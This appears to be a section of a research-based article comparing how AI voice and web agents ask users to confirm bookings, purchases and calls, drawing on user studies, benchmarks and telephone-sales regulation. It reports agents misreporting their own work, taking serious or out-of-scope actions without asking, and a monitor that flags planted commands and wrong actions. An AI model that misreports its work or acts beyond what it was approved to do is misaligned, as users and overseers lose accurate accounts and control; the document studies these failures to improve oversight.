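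In another task, a participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. A spoken "I've booked your Thursday flight" is no better evidence than that log, because both are the agent's own account of its work.

In the second study, the researchers tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Sensible steps can still lead to a wrong number, and following them seems to discourage people from looking elsewhere. *Dark Patterns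 Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a similar problem when people supervised a web agent on pages with manipulative designs. Supervision helped to avoid the manipulation, but people's attention narrowed to the agent's chosen path and they became less aware of what the page was doing.

The third study tested a new display that combined the checklist with links to the evidence. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

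| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from people refusing fewer correct answers. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with both the old display and the new one.

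The new display did change how confident people felt. Among those who used it, people who missed an error were more confident than people who caught one. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements caused this. The check marks came from the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly recorded as met still got one. A voice agent that mishears "Thursday" and reads back "Friday, as you asked" would reassure its caller in the same way.

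The study had so few participants that the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. But it shows that time alone isn't enough. The participants knew about AI agents, could search the web freely, and spent about four minutes on each answer, yet they still missed almost half of the errors.

### What more information leaves unrepaired

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 66 of 120 wrong requests with the plain prompt, 39 with the full history and 29 with the best screen. The added information prevented about 40% of the wrong approvals, or 56% if the drop from 39 to 29 is real, which is uncertain. People made the remaining wrong approvals with the necessary facts on the screen. Even with the best screen, they approved seven of the 40 requests that plainly conflicted with the instruction.

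Giving people more information helps only to a point, because missing information is only one reason for a wrong "yes". The invented caller with a catch rate of 27% knew enough to judge only half of the wrong proposals. If the agent supplied every missing fact and nothing else changed, the rate would double to 54%, and about 14 of the 30 wrong bookings in every 1,000 would still go through. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because a longer prompt is harder to follow and one that looks thorough may persuade people that they don't need to check it.

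A fuller explanation helps the user even less with a fare rule, because if the agent has the wrong fee, its explanation will be wrong too.

Other failures happen after the user has approved. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 failures, of which 7.5% were actions outside the task and 4.2% were serious actions taken without asking. A confirmation prompt might have stopped some of those. But in 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from the expected course, sometimes after the user had approved a plan, and in 10.3% it misreported what it had done.

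Most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running AI models, so the percentages may be quite different for bookings. The posts also report only failures that somebody noticed. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure that users rated as most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure before the researchers showed them examples.

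A travel company that measures its agent's errors by counting complaints will therefore undercount them, and may miss the worst ones. It could learn more by taking a random sample of completed calls and comparing what the caller asked for in the recording with what the agent read back and what the airline received.

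## Voice agents that make calls and bookings: their confirmation designs compared

A voice agent that phones a restaurant can't read the booking back to its user before the call, because the restaurant hasn't offered a table yet. Both Google and Grok's developer ask the user to approve the call before it starts, when some of the terms the agent will agree to are still unknown.

### Approving a plan before the call

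Google introduced Duplex, its automated calling system, in 2018. On 20 November 2026, Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* announced that Duplex was now part of Tasks in Gemini, the mode of the Gemini app that runs errands. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains the steps. Before dialling, Gemini shows the user the phone number and the information it intends to share. The user can add alternatives, such as 7:30 if 7:00 is full. Gemini can't give a card number or pay by phone. If the restaurant asks for something outside the plan, such as a deposit, Gemini ends the call and reports back, and the user can read a summary and a transcript.

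A separate feature for Google's Pixel 11 phones works in much the same way. Gemini shows the user a summary of the task and dials only after the user taps "Call for me", according to *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026). The user can then listen in, follow a live transcript or take over the call.

Approving a plan on a screen avoids several problems of spoken confirmation. Someone who reads "Friday, 7 p.m., two people" can check a calendar without keeping anyone waiting on the line. But they have approved only their own instructions. If the host offers a place on the waiting list for 7:30, Gemini has to decide whether that counts as the table the user wanted. If it decides wrongly, the user can find out only after the call. Gemini writes the summary, so the summary may repeat the mistake. The transcript is better evidence if the user reads it.

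The plan also has to be specific. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes an example in which the Google executive Josh Woodward asked for an early Friday service appointment for the family car. Gemini called two dealerships at once, booked a time and put it in Woodward's calendar in under five minutes. "Early" could mean 7:30 or 9:30, and a plan that included a latest acceptable time would make this clear. But an appointment like this is easy to change, so Google has good reason not to have Gemini ask the user again.

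Many businesses repeat a booking at the end of a call ("So that's Friday at 7:30 for two"). The agent then has to check the details, as an air traffic controller checks a pilot's read-back. Software doesn't get distracted as a controller does, but it can mishear. GeekRadar notes that Google's engineering post gives no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants.

### Grok's calls and who pays for mistakes

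Grok also asks for approval before each call. Verified users in the United States choose whom to call, then follow a live transcript and can join the call or hang up, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (4 December 2026).

Grok Bot may ask for the user's approval before accepting an offer. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a video in which the technology creator Peter Yang had the bot negotiate an internet bill with Comcast. During the call, which took about 25 minutes, the bot turned down three attempts to sell extra services and used a competitor's offer to get a lower price. It reportedly asked for Yang's approval before accepting the final terms.

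That second question is better timed because there are now a price and terms to approve. But it also puts the user under pressure, because a sales representative is waiting and the user could lose 25 minutes of work. The user may know only what the agent reports, so a two-year commitment it failed to mention would be as hard to catch as the 99-dollar change fee. A live transcript helps only if the user watches it, and most people delegate a call to avoid having to follow it.

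Hembree also read the Grok Bot terms of 31 October 2026, which make the customer the "caller of record" and responsible for the charges and commitments that result from the bot's actions, including ones the customer didn't intend or anticipate. The customer must also comply with laws on recording and robocalls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Hembree notes that the terms don't settle every question of liability. Elon Musk had earlier said that the company would cover an agent's mistaken purchases, but RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) points out that he gave no details and that company policy put the responsibility on the user.

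These terms weaken the company's incentive to find out how many errors its users catch. If it had to refund customers for wrong commitments, a low catch rate would cost it money. When customers bear the cost, their recorded approval may help the company in a dispute.

### Paying by screen or by voice

Gemini can't pay during a phone call, so users complete purchases on a screen. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* tells users to review the order and select "Pay with GPay". Google fills in the card and delivery address beforehand, which saves typing but lets users confirm without checking the address. Users can also set a hard spending cap, according to Newsroom America. The cap limits overspending but wouldn't stop Gemini from buying a 30-dollar charger with the wrong plug.

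For tasks in other apps, Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that Gemini can make mistakes. It tells users not to type sign-in or payment details into the chat, and to take control if the task requires them. Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini* promises users "complete control of every action", but Yan's participants also felt in control whichever design they used. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that, according to Google, the agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user.

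Amazon's Alexa can complete a purchase entirely by voice. It names a product and a price and asks whether to order it, and a household can also require a spoken code. The code confirms that the speaker is allowed to buy things, but not that they listened to the product and price. Alexa+, the newer version built on large language models, can also buy an item when it falls to a price the user has chosen, a feature Amazon announced in 2025. The user sets that price in advance, so they don't have to decide quickly.

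### Agents that must get a "yes"

τ-bench is a common test of customer-service agents, published by the software company Sierra in 2024. Its airline policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

The confirmation rule is clear, but τ-bench can't show whether the customer's "yes" works as oversight. A language model plays the customer, with the customer's goal in its instructions. Unlike a human caller, it doesn't get tired, need to check a diary or feel awkward about objecting. The test also scores the final state of the airline's database, so an agent can skip the confirmation question and still pass if it makes the right change.

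*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) added stricter scoring for speech. It tested 12 voice agents on 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare staff services and IT support, again with software playing the callers. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the right final record, keep to the facts and the company's policy, and correctly pronounce important details such as confirmation codes, dates and dollar amounts. To pass on experience, it had to keep the conversation moving, be brief enough to follow, and speak at the right moments. No agent passed both measures in more than half of its conversations.

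The accuracy score combines three requirements, so that result doesn't show how often an agent said a wrong code or amount. A company could easily miss such errors, because many voice agents write a reply and then pass it to a speech synthesiser. If the synthesiser mispronounces a correct code, the written log still shows the correct one.

When the text, the voice and the booking don't match, confirmation can fail in two ways. Suppose a caller asks for Thursday. If the agent is booking Thursday but says "Friday", an attentive caller will refuse a correct booking. If it says "Thursday" but is booking Friday, the caller can't detect the error. If five of every 50 wrong bookings are of this second kind, even a perfect listener could catch only 90% of the errors.

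Agents were also inconsistent. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario several times and compared the share of scenarios an agent passed at least once with the share it passed every time. The median gap in accuracy was 44 percentage points, so a company that tests its confirmation prompt only once per scenario may badly overestimate how reliably it works. Accents and background noise also lowered performance, by an average of about 31 points in the worst case. Callers whose accents the agent handles poorly will therefore have more mistakes to catch.

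### Seven ways to confirm a booking

A caller may approve a wrong booking because they don't know the relevant fact, don't check it, or don't want to object. No design in use deals with all three causes. The table below compares seven designs with the closest evidence from earlier experiments.

| Design | Cause of a wrong "yes" it addresses | Closest evidence | Untested in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
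| Yes/no question | Not checking, if it concerns a single detail | RoomLine's callers caught 90% of errors in explicit questions | Catch rate when the agent is rarely wrong |
| Full read-back | Not checking, when a shorter prompt would hide the error | Approach controllers missed 40% of wrong read-backs | How much callers miss as the list gets longer |
| User supplies or chooses the detail | Not checking; not wanting to object | Far fewer people gave the unlikely interpretation when Conrad and colleagues asked open questions | Whether callers will put up with repeating themselves |
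| Confirmation by text or screen | Not checking, because of poor memory or haste | With Hossain and colleagues' best screen, people still approved 24% of wrong requests | Whether callers open the message and read it |
| Limits set beforehand | Not checking; not wanting to object | In Yan's study, "ask" rules returned the decision to people, who mostly approved | Whether agents apply the limits correctly to a counteroffer |
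| Delay with undo | Not checking in time; not wanting to object during the call | RoomLine's callers later corrected 49 of 118 errors they had first let pass | How many callers look again before the deadline |
| Automated check first | Not knowing; not checking | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted commands | How many errors remain after the software mishears |

The yes/no question is the quickest design, but the weakest when it covers many details. A full read-back lets the caller hear an error, such as the wrong day, but it makes the prompt longer, and a tired caller can miss the error in a long list. The τ-bench rule therefore needs a limit on how many details an agent may list at once.

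Asking users to supply a detail themselves is probably the best way to check something they know. Google uses a version of this when it phones shops to check whether a product is in stock. Users answer a few questions about the product before the call, and Google then sends them a summary by text or email. A mistake in a stock check wastes only a little time, but the same approach would also suit an expensive booking.

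Limits work best when nobody can override them with a quick "yes". Gemini's ban on paying by phone is one example. A persuasive host can't get a deposit during the call, and the user can consider it later. But an agent allowed to spend up to 400 dollars still has to judge whether a 318-dollar fare meets the user's other conditions. Users also have to think of limits in advance, and someone who has never heard of a change fee won't set a limit on it.

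Undo is useful because people sometimes notice an error only when they are no longer busy with the call. In the United States, airlines must either hold a reservation for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel it for free within 24 hours, provided the flight is at least a week away. This rule applies to airlines, so a caller who books through a travel agency needs to know whether the agency offers the same terms. Undo also depends on the caller checking the booking again, which the agent can prompt by adding the flight to their calendar. A Friday return may then appear next to a Friday morning meeting in Boston.

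Only the automated check can supply a fact that the caller lacks. It must get that fact from an independent source, such as the airline's current terms, because a second model that reads only the first agent's notes will approve the same wrong fee. Checking the original audio as well may catch some transcription errors, though two speech recognisers may well get the same mumbled word wrong.

### What telephone sales showed about a recorded "yes"

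Regulators faced a similar problem long before voice agents. After competition began in the American long-distance market, some telephone companies switched customers to their own service without permission, a practice called "slamming". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required companies to verify each switch. One approved method was third-party verification, in which an independent company asked the customer to confirm the switch aloud and recorded the answers.

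The rules address several weaknesses of an ordinary confirmation prompt. The verifier can't belong to the telephone company, have a financial reason to confirm the sale, or work in the same place as the sales staff. The salesperson must leave the call once the verifier is on the line. The verifier must establish that the person has authority over the account, wants to change companies, and understands that this is a change of company rather than something like an upgrade to an existing service. The company must keep the recording for at least two years.

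A voice agent that proposes a booking and asks for a "yes" has none of this separation. The same software takes the request, describes the booking and records the approval. The company that runs it may also earn a commission when the customer agrees.

Even with an independent verifier, sales staff could mislead customers about the purpose of the call and then use the recording as proof of consent. In 2016 the FCC proposed a fine of 29.6 million dollars against four related companies. It accused them of, among other things, slamming, adding unauthorised charges and submitting fabricated recordings as evidence that customers had agreed.

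In 2018 the FCC changed its rules so that a material misrepresentation on the sales call makes the customer's authorisation invalid, even if a verifier later recorded a "yes". It also decided to suspend companies that abuse third-party verification from using it for five years. The new rule covers customers who answer every verification question truthfully but don't know what they are agreeing to because they were misled. Someone who approves a "Flex" fare after a voice agent wrongly describes it is in much the same position, although no one has tried to deceive them.

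European law allows a stricter approach for contracts made by telephone. Article 8(6) of Directive 2011/83, the EU's main law on consumer rights, lets member states require the seller to confirm the offer, and the consumer is then bound only after signing it or sending written consent. States may also require these confirmations to be on a durable medium, such as paper or email. Under such a rule, a consumer who says "yes" on the phone but never answers the follow-up message has bought nothing, whereas implicit confirmation would treat that silence as consent.

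The rule is optional, and France, for example, has used it for calls from sellers to consumers. It also wouldn't cover the Boston caller, because most of the directive, including Article 8(6), doesn't apply to passenger transport. It could apply to the customer who changes a phone contract by voice, if the change amounts to a new contract.

Written consent gives people time and something to check, but the American and European rules include no figure for how often people catch errors this way. Regulators designed the rules mainly to stop sellers from inventing consent or pressuring people into it. A voice agent can make an honest mistake with a customer who is eager to buy, and that customer may approve the text message as quickly as they said yes on the call. The fare may also rise before the customer replies. An agent could avoid this by reserving the fare first and buying it only after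 the customer approves the message.

### How often to ask

A company also has to decide how many confirmation prompts to use. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of saving time. If an agent asks for approval only at the end of a long task, one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If it asks after every step, the user spends most of the time approving correct work.

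The researchers watched eight people supervise an agent and found a recurring sequence. A person checks the work so far, finds the step where it went wrong, corrects that step, and has the agent redo the ones after it. Their model estimates how long these activities will take and places checks to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, the model's intermediate checks cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

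A simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each step has a probability p of being wrong, a check takes k seconds, and redoing a step takes t seconds. If the user checks after every m steps, the checks cost k/m seconds per step. An error waits about m/2 steps for the next check, so redoing work costs roughly p × t × m/2 seconds per step. The total is lowest when:

m = √(2k / pt)

If a check takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds and the error rate is 3%, the best interval between checks is about six steps. At a 1% error rate, the interval rises to ten steps. Better agents therefore need fewer checks, but the number of checks falls more slowly than the error rate.

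This calculation assumes that the user notices every error at the next check and that the agent can redo any step. Both assumptions can fail on a booking call. The agent can repeat a flight search in seconds, so it has little reason to ask permission for one. But it may not be able to reverse a purchase, so it should confirm the details that matter just before paying, even if it confirmed some of them earlier. A calculation that only minimizes time would also leave out habituation, in which each unnecessary question may make the next one less effective.

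### A thousand bookings with 50 errors

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 bookings and 50 are wrong. If users catch 13.6% of the wrong bookings, as in the Claude Code experiment, about 43 go ahead. If they catch 45%, as with Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt, about 28 do. The plain prompt also had a false refusal rate of 8.3%, so users would turn down about 79 of the 950 correct bookings.

These figures are only illustrative, because both rates come from people reading a screen and neither experiment involved travel bookings. The Claude Code experiment didn't measure false refusals, so the figure of 79 correct bookings refused applies only to the case with the 45% catch rate. In that case, users refuse about 23 wrong bookings and more than three times as many correct ones. A company that counted all 101 or 102 refusals as errors caught would greatly overestimate how well its customers spot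 them.

A weak confirmation prompt can still be worth using. Under the earlier assumptions, a wrong booking costs 100 dollars to fix and a ten-second check costs ten cents. If refusing a correct booking wastes two minutes, or 1.20 dollars, prompts with a 45% catch rate would prevent about 2,250 dollars of losses and cost about 195 dollars in users' time. Even at 13.6%, they would prevent 680 dollars of losses, well above the cost if the false refusal rate were the same. But if only five in 1,000 bookings were wrong, the same prompts would cost about 200 dollars and prevent about 68 dollars of losses at the lower catch rate or 225 at the higher one. As agents improve, asking users to confirm every booking becomes harder to justify, even though some customers will still end up with the wrong flight.

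An automated check could reduce the number of questions, but the result depends on what the agent asks when the check finds a problem. Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 89% of wrong actions and 4% of correct ones in scripted tests. At those rates, it would flag about 45 of the 50 wrong bookings and 40 of the correct ones. Suppose the agent asks the caller a plain yes/no question about each flagged booking and makes the rest without asking. If callers again refuse 45% of the wrong bookings they are asked about, about 30 wrong bookings go ahead, slightly more than if the agent had asked about all 1,000. The main gain is that callers would answer about 85 questions instead of 1,000 and refuse about three correct bookings instead of 79.

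The agent could do better by asking about the conflict itself. If the monitor finds "Thursday" in the request and "Friday" in the booking, the agent can ask "Which day are you flying home?" and correct the booking from the answer. RoomLine's callers corrected 90% of the errors in explicit questions. If the agent's question fixed the same share of the flagged errors, about ten wrong bookings would remain.
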